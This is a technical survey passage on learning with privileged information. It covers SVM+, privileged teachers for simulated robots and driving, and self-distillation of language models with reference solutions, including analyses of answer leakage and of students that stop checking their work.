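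*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) tries to get better evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. Each one only has to work in its own maze, and the robot combines them into an estimate of the true reward. The calculation assumes that the rewards are independent given the true reward, which is convenient but doubtful when one person writes them all. A designer who did not think about red tiles in the first maze may well overlook them in the next nine, and ten rewards with the same omission are hardly better evidence than one.

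## Experiments that give extra information only during training

A pathologist who labels a biopsy image as cancer can also write a sentence explaining why. That sentence might help a program learn to classify such images, even if the program later has only the pixels because surgeons can't wait for a report. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, named this kind of training *learning using privileged information*. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, describes one of their experiments, in which a classifier had to tell handwritten 5s from 8s in 10-by-10-pixel images. An expert supplied a poetic description of the training digits, which the researchers turned into 21 numbers, such as "two-part-ness" from 0 to 5 and "aggressiveness" from 0 to 2. After training, the classifier had to work from the pixels alone.

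### Descriptions as a guide to difficult examples

Their method extends the support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin on either side. If the classes overlap, no boundary fits every example, so the SVM gives each training example a *slack*, the amount by which it misses its side of the margin, and penalizes the total slack. It must therefore estimate N boundary coefficients and ℓ slacks, or N + ℓ numbers, from only ℓ examples.

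Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, explain that the upper bound on a classifier's error shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of training examples, if some boundary separates the classes, but only in proportion to 1/√ℓ if none does. A bound that takes 320 examples in the first case therefore takes 100,000 in the second. A teacher who could state the correct slack of every example (how far it violates the margin) would restore the faster rate, because the learner would then have only the N coefficients to estimate.

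Real teachers don't know the slacks. The extended method, SVM+, estimates them from the teacher's description x\*:

ξ = w\*·x\* + b\*

Here ξ is the slack, and the method learns w\* and b\* together with the boundary. If digits described as unstable tend to be the ambiguous ones, SVM+ can accept large slacks for them and fit the boundary to the clearer examples. After training, the classifier doesn't need the descriptions, w\*, or b\*.

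The faster rate requires descriptions informative enough, and slack functions simple enough, for the slack function to be learned faster than usual. It has to be learned from the same ℓ examples, normally at the slow rate of 1/√ℓ, which would cancel the gain. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) sets out conditions of this kind for a related method. Vapnik and Izmailov conjecture that a good teacher can meet such conditions.

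In their own experiment, Vapnik and Izmailov tested a different method, which predicts the privileged information instead of the slacks. The task was to decide whether an aerial picture contained a target. A wide-view camera supplied 15 features, and a high-resolution camera, available only in training, supplied another 116. They trained a regression to predict each of the 116 features from the 15, then gave a classifier the 15 real features and the 116 predictions. They repeated this on 50 random training sets of each size, from 64 to 192 pictures.

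With 192 pictures, the predictions closed almost 70 per cent of the gap in error between a classifier with the 15 features and one with the real 116. The classifier with the real features still made half as many errors as the one with predictions. These figures imply that the plain classifier made about 4.3 errors for every one made with the real 116 features. The gain from the predictions is large, but the experiment had no control with 116 predicted features unrelated to the high-resolution pictures, so some of the gain might come simply from having more features.

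### Doubts about where the gain comes from

In *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) also reported better accuracy in image classification when they used object attributes, bounding boxes and tags as privileged information. But an SVM that gives each training example its own weight can find the same solution as SVM+. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Learning Using Privileged Information*, this weighted SVM can outperform SVM+ without any privileged information if there is plenty of extra data to learn the weights from.

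*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reran experiments with two newer methods. In one of them, *generalized distillation*, a teacher network learns from the ordinary and privileged inputs, and a student with only the ordinary inputs learns from a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. In one artificial task, the privileged input was each example's exact distance from the class boundary before random noise was added. With 200 training examples, the student reached 95 per cent accuracy, while a network trained without a teacher reached 87 per cent. With 2,000 examples, both reached 95 per cent.

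In another experiment, the teacher saw digits at 28 by 28 pixels and the student at 7 by 7. The original researchers had stopped training after 50 passes through the data, when the student was ahead. When Provodin and colleagues trained for longer, the difference disappeared. They also note that training the teacher had taken another 50 passes.

The other method, TRAM, trains a network's shared layers through an output branch that receives the privileged information, then trains a second branch without it for use after training. Replacing the information with zeros gave the same results in an artificial task, which suggests TRAM's advantage there came from the network's design.

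Provodin and colleagues then tried both methods on four real data sets. For the first two, the scores below measure how well a classifier ranks cases, from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect ranking. For the other two, the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Data set | Teacher with privileged inputs | Distilled student | TRAM | No privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat buyers | 73.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
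| Heart disease | 67.4 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Smokers and drinkers | 73.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 |

The privileged inputs clearly helped the teachers, but neither method passed any of that benefit on. This is consistent with the aerial experiment, which used at most 192 pictures, whereas the asteroid data alone contain about 90,000 cases. Privileged information that only speeds up learning adds little when there are that many examples.

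The datasets also differ in whether the student could ever have matched the teacher. A pathologist's report describes the image, so all its information about the tissue comes from the image. In the repeat-buyers data, the privileged inputs record whether the customer clicked on an item or put it in the cart, which happens after the prediction. Much of the teacher's ten-point lead may therefore come from facts that the student's inputs don't contain, and no training method can transfer those.

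### Teachers trained on a simulator's state

A robot's mistakes matter more than a classifier's, because its actions determine what it observes next. A simulator has the full state available at every moment, so designers often use one to train a robot as follows:

1. They train a teacher on the state, for example the exact positions of all obstacles. This is relatively easy because the state is a short list of relevant numbers.
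2. They run the simulator and record, for each moment, the teacher's action and what the student's sensors would have registered, such as a camera image.
3. They train the student to predict the teacher's action from the sensor readings. This is called *behaviour cloning*.
4. Often they then let the student act, ask the teacher what it would have done in the situations the student got into, and add the answers to the training data. This is the DAgger algorithm.
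5. They discard the teacher and use the student.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) made this approach well known with *Learning by Cheating*, a study of driving in the CARLA simulator. Their teacher saw an overhead map of the road showing all vehicles and pedestrians, and learned to drive by imitating recorded expert drives. The student had a forward-facing camera. Because the teacher was a program, it could show the student what to do in any situation the student reached, including what to do if the route went left instead of right. The student was the first system to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark, and it committed about a tenth as many driving infractions as the previous best system. This was a favourable case for copying because the map mostly showed things that were also visible to the camera, in a form that was easier to learn from.

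Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot to walk in simulation. The teacher's policy received the joint readings and a code of eight numbers computed from the simulator's values for friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. Much of this privileged information was unavailable to the student, so a second network learned to estimate the code from the robot's joint readings and actions over the previous half second. In simulated tests, the policy succeeded in 76.2 per cent of runs with the true code and 73.5 per cent with the estimate. A policy trained under the same varied conditions without any code succeeded in 62.4 per cent, so the estimate kept most of the true code's benefit.

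### What a history of movement can reveal

A robot can estimate friction from its past actions and observations because friction changes what happens after an action. Suppose a robot pushes a stationary 10 kg crate across a floor with a force of 50 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.1, the crate accelerates at about 4 metres per second squared, and if it is 0.4, at about 1.1. After a tenth of a second, the crate's speed is about 0.4 metres per second in the first case and 0.11 in the second, so a robot that measures this speed and remembers how hard it pushed can tell the two floors apart.

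The robot has to push hard enough, though. At 5 newtons the crate doesn't move on either floor, so the histories are identical. For the same reason, a walking robot learns little about how slippery the ground is until a foot starts to slip. Its past steps also contain no information about an ice patch further ahead unless the ground it has already crossed hints at it.

A goal told only to the teacher is different because it doesn't affect how anything moves. If the target is one of four corners, chosen at random, what the student senses on its way to a corner doesn't depend on whether that corner is the target. Its history can only rule out corners it has already visited. More memory helps it avoid returning to them, but its first choice will always be a guess.

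### Limiting the teacher to shared information

Mammadov and colleagues designed RAIL, the method that trains the teacher on a code shared with the student, for cases like this. They alternate between training the code and training the policy. First they run the teacher in the simulator and record what the teacher and the student each observe at every moment. Then they hold the policy fixed and train two encoders, one for each kind of observation, on three losses.

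The *contrastive loss* makes each teacher observation match the student observation from the same moment and not those from other moments. If zᵢ is the teacher's code at moment i and wᵢ is the student's, it is

−log [ exp(zᵢ·wᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·wⱼ / τ) ],

averaged over the recorded moments and over both directions of matching, with τ a learned scale. The target corner doesn't help with this matching, since the student's observation at the start is the same whichever corner is the target. The agent's position does help, so it stays in the code.

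For a good match, zᵢ only has to be closer to wᵢ than to the alternatives, so the two codes can still differ slightly. A policy can react strongly to small differences in its input, so the *alignment loss* pushes the paired codes to be the same. The *stability loss* penalises encoder updates that change the current policy's outputs, because otherwise the policy would have to keep relearning what its inputs mean.

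Finally, they freeze the encoders so that further training doesn't change them. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning on the teacher's codes. The student later uses the same policy with its own encoder.

The approach was tested on four simulated tasks:

- In Corners, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and only the teacher knows the target corner.
- In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid of random obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, and the student sees only the three in front of it.
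- In CollectHealth, the agent collects five boxes in a room. The teacher gets their positions, and the student gets its last five camera images.
- In QuarterCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has to move forward as fast as possible. The teacher gets the joint positions and speeds, and the student gets the right half of the last four video frames.

The table gives the student's results, averaged over five training runs. The first three columns are success rates (in CollectHealth, the share of boxes collected), and the last is total reward.

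| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| COSIL (student learns from reward, plus a term for agreeing with the teacher) | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −308 |
| SITT (teacher loses reward for being hard to copy) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
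| Reinforcement learning from the student's observations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

A control experiment shows that missing information caused most of the failures. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations, or whole video frames in QuarterCheetah, the first four methods matched or nearly matched their teachers. Behaviour cloning's score rose from 0.24 to 1.00 in Corners and from −268 to 2,113 in QuarterCheetah.

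Blocking the gradients was also essential. Without it, the student's success rate fell to 0.28, even though the teacher still solved Corners every time. When the gradients were blocked, a separate network trained to read the target corner from the teacher's code was right 25.4 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, although the agent's position could be read perfectly from the same code.

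A student can have a success rate of 1.00 in Corners and still lose reward by not knowing the target. A teacher that knows which corner has the target gets there in 4 steps. Without that knowledge, the best plan is to go to any corner and then follow the walls, which takes 16 steps on average and 28 at most. Both plans always succeed within the limit of 60 steps. But each step reduces the reward by 0.01 and reaching the target earns 1, so the average reward is 0.96 with the knowledge and 0.84 without it. RAIL's reported gap of zero in Corners compares the student with a teacher that was itself restricted.

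The QuarterCheetah comparison is harder to interpret. RAIL's restricted teacher scored 2,628, while the unrestricted teacher used for behaviour cloning scored 2,187. Having less information can't explain the restricted teacher's higher score. The unrestricted teacher and the student trained directly by reinforcement learning both used a lower learning rate, because their training had been unstable at the standard rate. Some of RAIL's lead on QuarterCheetah may therefore come from easier training.

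The May 2026 predecessor used the same three losses and gradient blocking on TunnelVision and a version of CollectHealth with smaller camera turns. Mammadov and colleagues reported student success rates of 1.00 and 0.98, compared with 0.72 and 0.51 for SITT. The predecessor's encoders were entirely separate, while RAIL's share their final layers. When the later study tested separate encoders, the student's success rate in TunnelVision was only 0.60, compared with 1.00 in May, so the result seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the basic design.

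The teacher must also receive enough information to work out what the student can see. In TunnelVision, the teacher gets the agent's orientation, which it doesn't need for crossing the grid itself. Its encoder needs the orientation to identify the three squares in the student's view and drop the rest.

### Fine-tuning the student or informing only the critic

A designer can also leave the teacher unrestricted and correct the student afterwards with reinforcement learning, using the student's own sensors. Mammadov and colleagues object that this brings back the resource-intensive training that the teacher was meant to avoid. In the May paper they add that a cloned student has a policy but no critic, and that fine-tuning without a matching critic can make the student worse. In Corners, the student would have to learn by trial and error to leave a wrong corner and try the next, because the teacher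 never does this.

Another option is to give the state only to the critic, as in the asymmetric methods described earlier, so the actor has no teacher to copy. The actor still has to discover useful behaviour such as looking around, and in simulation every step of its training requires a rendered image.

RAIL needs rendered images too, but its policy learns from the compact code. On QuarterCheetah, it took about four hours, compared with seven for reinforcement learning from images with the same number of steps. Its encoders can also be reused. After training on one version of CollectHealth, Mammadov and colleagues froze the encoders, rewarded collecting a different kind of object, and trained a new policy using only the teacher's observations. The student collected 83 per cent of the new objects, compared with 84 per cent when they retrained everything.

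Neither paper includes a fine-tuned student or an asymmetric critic among its baselines, so the experiments don't show whether RAIL would beat them. For small observations, the simplest method, reinforcement learning without a teacher, may be enough. It solved both grid tasks perfectly, while COSIL, which added a privileged teacher to the student's reinforcement learning, never succeeded in TunnelVision.

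### When more input makes an imitator worse

Giving the student more information doesn't always help. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A student that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving very well, but the light is an effect of braking, not a reason to brake. A student that can't see the dashboard has to look for pedestrians instead.

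The student's own previous action can mislead it in the same way. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 video frames, the rule "do what you did last time" is right in 98 per cent of frames. But a car that starts out not braking and follows this rule will never brake. De Haan and colleagues found this effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games, where adding the previous action to the input made imitators perform worse. To fix this, they trained one policy that could work with many subsets of the inputs, then chose the right subset by asking the expert a few questions or by trying the candidates in the environment.

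In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) later studied students that could identify a hidden fact from their history. Students trained only on recorded demonstrations treated their own early mistakes as if the expert had made them, and kept repeating them. In several control tasks, these students did worse with a history than without one. Students that also acted during training learned to recover from their mistakes and to use the history to identify the hidden fact.

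The same thing probably happened to the cloned student in Corners. Its input included its previous action, which in the teacher's demonstrations points straight at the target. When the student acts for itself, its first move is a guess, which it then follows as if it came from a teacher who knew the target. A student that picks a corner at random and sticks to it would succeed one time in four, close to the measured 0.24. When its input also included the target, the student scored 1.00, so the previous action did no harm once the student could see what the teacher's moves were based on.

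### What simulations leave open about physical robots

*Learning by Cheating* and both studies by Mammadov and colleagues took place entirely in simulation. RAIL needs teacher and student observations of the same moment, which a simulator provides automatically. In a real room, someone would have to install equipment to track the boxes, or train in simulation and hope that the student's encoder gives real camera images the same codes as rendered ones. Even small mismatches could badly hurt the student's performance. Without the alignment loss, the teacher in TunnelVision still succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the student succeeded only 66 per cent of the time.

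A simulator also determines which hidden quantities affect the history. If it leaves out motor delay, a network trained in it to estimate friction may give too high an estimate when a real motor responds slowly. Collisions also matter more outside the simulator, because a simulated run that ends in one starts again.

Kumar and colleagues tested their walking robot outdoors without further training. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing, and got down a flight of steps in 70 per cent of attempts, although it had never trained on stairs. The robot had no camera, so it could not detect a step before its foot reached it. The failures may have come from this missing information or from differences between the simulator and the real robot. One could find out by running the same policy on the same steps in the simulator. If the robot also falls in about 30 per cent of simulated attempts,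 a more accurate simulator is unlikely to help much, and a camera or some training on stairs would be worth trying first.

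## Experiments with language models whose teacher sees the answer

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. Putting a worked solution in the prompt changes these probabilities, so a designer can use the model as a better-informed teacher of itself. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, do this in four steps:

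1. The student gets a problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher is the same model with a reference solution added to its prompt. It goes through the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next token, but writes nothing itself.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. After training, the student gets only the problem.

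This is *self-distillation*, the most common form of *privileged on-policy distillation*. "On-policy" means that the teacher responds to text the student wrote, just as the DAgger teacher responds to a robot's mistakes. The privileged text can also be a demonstration or feedback on the student's attempt.

Let hₜ be the problem plus the student's first t − 1 tokens, z the privileged text, q the teacher's probabilities and π the student's. For an attempt of n tokens, the loss is

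L = (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | hₜ, z) log [ q(v | hₜ, z) / π(v | hₜ) ],

averaged over problems and attempts. The inner sum runs over every possible next token v and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on what an agent can use. Only π changes in training.

In an invented example, the answer to a word problem is 42, the student has written only "Let me work this out", and there are three possible next tokens.

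| Next token | Student | Teacher with the solution | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| Maybe | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| 42 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 2.04 |

The loss of 1.70 comes entirely from "42". Training therefore pushes the student to state the answer before doing any work. If the student gives 20 answers equal probability at this point, the student that best imitates the teacher writes a number 60 per cent of the time and the right number 3 per cent of the time.

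This information gap differs from the one in the two-door task because the text of the problem determines the answer. The student can work out that the answer is 42, but it doesn't have the answer at its first token. It can learn from the teacher how to work out the answer, or it can pick up the habits of a writer who already has it.

### Gains from solutions, demonstrations and error messages

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on up to 30,000 maths problems with worked solutions. They compared self-distillation with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the only feedback is whether each final answer is correct. The scores are average percentages on three sets of competition problems.

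| Parameters | Before training | GRPO, best result | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The best results overstate how well both methods work, because they come from whichever point in training scored highest on the test. At a fixed 100 steps of self-distillation, only the smallest model clearly gained more than it did from GRPO at its best. Self-distillation needed much less text generation, though. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

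Feedback worked well in programming. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher the error messages and failed tests from the student's own attempt, or an earlier successful attempt if there was one. With this method, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 per cent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2 per cent with GRPO. In one example, the student writes a function that lists the numbers up to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." This feedback lowers the teacher's probabilities where the code contains the mistake and barely changes them elsewhere.

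In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations as the teacher's privileged text. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of examples without a demonstration and all of them with one. They read 50 of the answers it wrote with a demonstration and found the reasoning valid in every case. A teacher can therefore do more than copy its privileged text, but its reasoning may still be too abrupt for a student without that text to follow.

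### Probability on tokens the student finds implausible

*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) measured how far the teacher's suggestions lie beyond what the student could produce. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote attempts at 1,000 maths problems. Zhang then computed the next-token probabilities along each attempt under three conditions: with no solution in the prompt, with a partial solution, and with the full solution.

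One measure compares the 16 likeliest tokens of teacher and student. If they share 12, the disagreement is 4/16, or 25 per cent. The other, the *support gap*, is the total probability the teacher gives to tokens the student considers implausible:

M = Σ q(v | hₜ, z), over all v with π(v | hₜ) < τ.

In the invented example, a threshold τ of 0.05 makes "42" the only implausible token, so M is 0.60.

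Both measures rose near the end of the attempt and were higher when the privileged text was longer. With texts of more than 1,024 tokens, the support gap grew substantially over the last 40 per cent of the attempt. Zhang attributes this to the student's work gradually drifting away from the reference solution while the teacher continues to favour it. The rise could also have a more innocent explanation, since a teacher that corrects a wrong answer the student is about to write will also favour a token to which the student gives a low probability. The support gap alone doesn't distinguish a useful correction from a leap to the answer.

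Disagreement can also be concentrated near the start. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the first quarter of the text they scored had a disproportionate share of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They used a smaller model, and their teacher was in a mode that writes long reasoning before answering.

Zhang also had the teacher write four answers to each of 5,000 problems. At least one of the four was correct for 90.18 per cent of problems when the privileged text was shorter than 128 tokens, but for only 9.09 per cent when it was 768 to 1,024 tokens long. In the groups with longer texts, showing the teacher the full solution gave results up to 9.1 points worse than showing it a partial one.

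This apparent failure may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems, since harder problems tend to have longer solutions. The figures of 9.09 and 9.1 per cent both match one eleventh, so the group with the longest solutions may have had as few as 11 problems. If so, one problem made the difference between the full and partial solutions.

Zhang also tested how well the teacher separates correct attempts from incorrect ones by adding up, for each attempt, how much likelier its tokens were under the teacher than under the student. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, this total was higher for the correct one 77.9 per cent of the time when the teacher saw the full solution and 76.6 per cent when it saw the partial one. The difference between the two teachers' totals was higher for the correct attempt only 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the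 useful signal was therefore already in the partial solution.

### Anchoring the target to half a solution

Zhang's remedy, anchored residual distillation, uses two teachers. One sees the first half of the solution without the final answer, and the other sees everything. The student's target is

log q_λ = log q_half + λ (log q_full − log q_half) − C,

where C makes the probabilities add up to one. With λ = 0 the student copies the half-informed teacher, and with λ = 1 the fully informed one. In the invented example, suppose the half-informed teacher gives "First", "Maybe" and "42" probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. With λ = 0.6, the target for "42" is then 0.35 instead of 0.60.

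Zhang compared this with the untrained model, ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions, and copying either teacher alone. All scores are percentages, and no student saw privileged text during the test.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Half solution | Full solution | Anchored residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 61.8 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| AMC23 (maths) | 45.0 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
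| HumanEval (code) | 79.2 | 76.8 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 77.5 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 80.4 |
| SciKnowEval (chemistry) | 32.1 | 47.4 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 58.7 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 53.2 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| Average | 58.2 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 70.3 |

Copying the fully informed teacher helped here, raising the average by almost ten points. The anchored method added another 2.3 points, but its two maths scores come from different values of λ. The 74.6 on MATH500 used λ = 0.8, which gave 55.0 on AMC23, and the 57.5 on AMC23 used λ = 0.6, which gave 71.6 on MATH500. Using the default of 0.6 for both cuts the lead to about 1.9 points. AMC23 has 40 problems, so a lead of 2.5 points there is one problem.

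The anchored method did best on long attempts, where it beat full copying by 5.1 points at 512 to 768 tokens and by 7.2 points at 768 to 1,024. It also reduced what Zhang calls shortcuts, such as references to an unseen solution or certainty without working. At the end of training, a rule-based detector found 18 shortcuts in 5,000 responses, compared with 23 for full copying; the averages over all of training were 7.5 and 13.0. Even 23 in 5,000 is less than 0.5%, so if leakage explains the difference in accuracy, most of the leakage must take forms the detector misses.

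*MASS* (2026) also weakens the teacher's dependence on one text, by averaging its predictions over several partly masked copies of the solution.

### Students that cite a solution they have never seen

The clearest sign of leakage is student output that mentions the teacher's private text. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with solutions from a much larger model. On a problem about average prices, the trained student's answer assumed there were nine prices because "the reference solution" used nine values, but its prompt contained no reference solution. Such mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked after 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

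Yang and colleagues explain this with a version of the averaging result. They split the loss into two parts:

loss = distance from the teacher's average + I(Y; R | X, Y_<t).

The second term is the mutual information between the teacher's next token Y and the privileged text R, given the problem X and the attempt so far. It measures how much the teacher's choice depends on text the student doesn't have. The student cannot reduce this term, and on average it doesn't affect the direction of training. But each individual solution does shift the direction of training, and Yang and colleagues argue that these shifts don't cancel out and that the student memorises links between problems and solutions.

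The equation is proved, but the inference from it to memorisation relies on an argument about how training usually goes. The decline in the experiment could also have other causes. Self-distillation ran at ten times GRPO's learning rate, and the teacher was updated from the student every ten steps, so changes in the student's behaviour could feed back into the teacher.

Leakage of this kind doesn't always happen. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) looked for it by measuring the frequency of words such as "hint" and "secret". These words became more common in text the model wrote with the privileged information, but not meaningfully more common when the student was tested without it.

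### Students that stop checking their work

A student can also learn to write as if it had seen the answer, without mentioning a solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 hard maths problems and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

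| In the prompt | Correct | Average tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The full solutions were around 13,000 tokens long, far longer than the texts with which Zhang's teacher failed, so length alone doesn't make a teacher unreliable.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the model scored 54.8 before fine-tuning, 51.0 after training on answers written from the problem alone, and 20.2 after training on answers written with the solution. The answers written with the solution left out the checking that a writer without it needs to do.

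This was ordinary fine-tuning on finished texts. When Kim and colleagues used Hübotter and colleagues' on-policy method with full solutions, the AIME score still fell by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. When they added a penalty on the ten words to GRPO, the answers became shorter and less accurate, which suggests that losing expressions of doubt causes part of the harm. The effect was smaller than with self-distillation, so this loss probably isn't the whole cause.

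The variety of the problems helps explain why the same method did so well elsewhere. Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry questions come in six types, and the test uses the same types as the training, so a student can safely drop much of its checking. In Kim and colleagues' maths experiments, self-distillation on 128 problems or fewer quickly produced high training scores with much shorter answers, but made the student worse on unseen competition problems.

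### What the solution itself contributes

A teacher given the solution knows the answer, but its prompt is also longer than the student's, contains mathematical writing and may ask for a different style. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, separated the effect of knowing the answer from the effects of these other differences by showing the teacher the solution to a different problem. The teacher's prompt stated that this example was neither a solution to the current problem nor a hint.

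Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, without long reasoning, rose from 28.5 to 45.0 when its teacher saw the right solutions and to 55.8 when its teacher saw the unrelated ones. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 49.9 to about 55.4 with either. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than the answer. The content of the example still mattered, since physics solutions made the student worse at algebra.

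Qwen3 models have a direct mode and a thinking mode, which writes long reasoning before answering. Zhao and colleagues paired a student in direct mode with a teacher in thinking mode, so the student could learn from the teacher even if the teacher had no solution. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the student's improvement this explains. For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote six kinds of reference that all gave the same answer, and compared them with giving no reference. These are Qwen3-1.7B's gains on new problems of the same kind after 100 training steps.

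| What the teacher saw | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| No reference | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 |
| The correct answer only | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| The complete reasoning | 2.38 |

Only the polished solution gave some evidence of an extra benefit, about 1.3 points, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points at step 50, but by step 100 every version had fallen below the untrained model.

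The same references became harmful when the student wrote long reasoning during training. By step 50, gains had turned into losses in both models. Zhang and colleagues also found that the teacher discouraged words of doubt in both set-ups, including the one where the references helped, which suggests that loss of doubt does not fully explain the harm. The two set-ups also differ in more than the style of the attempts, because the training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is all of a direct answer but just the opening of a long one.

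### Telling a method from hindsight

A designer should test a student on new kinds of problems, without the privileged text, to find out whether it has learned a method. Scores on the training problems, or on similar ones, can rise while the student gets worse at reasoning. To measure how much of any gain came from the privileged information, the designer can train two more students, one with a teacher that sees an unrelated solution and one with a teacher that sees none. The teacher and students should use the same writing modes in all three cases.

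The teacher's own success is a poor guide to how well the student will learn from it. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared several ways of recording a successful run in a simulated household. A bare list of actions helped almost every model most when it was in the prompt, but it was the worst record for training. An agent can follow such a list without learning how to choose the actions.

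Counting references to an unseen solution will catch obvious leakage, and tracking length and words of doubt may catch a change of style, but neither proves that the student has memorised anything. To test for memorisation, *Leaky Students* (2026) examined answers that trained students wrote from scratch, and could often identify which reference answers their teachers had seen. A simpler test is to change a number in a training problem so that the answer changes. A student that has learned a method should get the new answer, while one that has memorised the solution will tend to give the old one.

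### Learning from a verdict

GRPO also relies on the designer's knowledge of the answer, but only to mark the student's attempts. In its simplest form, it gives every token in an attempt the same credit:

A = r − average r of the group,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts out of eight are correct, every token in those two gets 0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. The verdict contains at most one bit of information per attempt and doesn't show where a mistake occurred. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the student learns nothing. In Zhao and colleagues' GRPO run with the smallest model, this happened in more than half of the batches within 100 steps.

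With GRPO, the student learns only from attempts it wrote without seeing the solution. If it reached the right answer by writing "maybe" and checking a step, GRPO reinforces the checking too. It can also reinforce a lucky guess or a pointless detour, because it gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

Yang and colleagues combined the two methods. The verdict determines whether an attempt is reinforced or discouraged, and the teacher's output sets how strongly this is done at each token, between 0.8 and 1.2 times the ordinary amount. In the invented example, the teacher gives "42" a probability 30 times as high as the student does, but in a correct attempt this would raise the token's credit by only 20 per cent. "Maybe" would lose 20 per cent of its credit and still be reinforced. On five benchmarks that combine images and reasoning, the untrained model averaged 51.5, self-distillation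 52.5, GRPO 53.9 and the combination 56.2.

The combination needed only the final answer as privileged text, while plain self-distillation received full solutions. The text for the combination is therefore easier to prepare, but the comparison changed both the text and the way the student learned from it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) argues that privileged text is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the bare answer and the complete reasoning gave nearly the same gain, so a designer can't yet rely on that rule alone to choose a safe text and still has to train a student with each candidate.

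## Experiments that vary what the agent is told

Suppose a programmer reports a bug to a coding agent in two sentences and leaves out the error message. The agent can try to reproduce the error by running the program, ask for the message, or guess. To measure how much the missing message matters, a researcher can give the same agent the bug with the complete report, with the short one, and with the short one plus someone who answers questions. The program and the tests that score the repair stay the same, so apart from chance, any difference in the score comes from what the agent was told or could find out.

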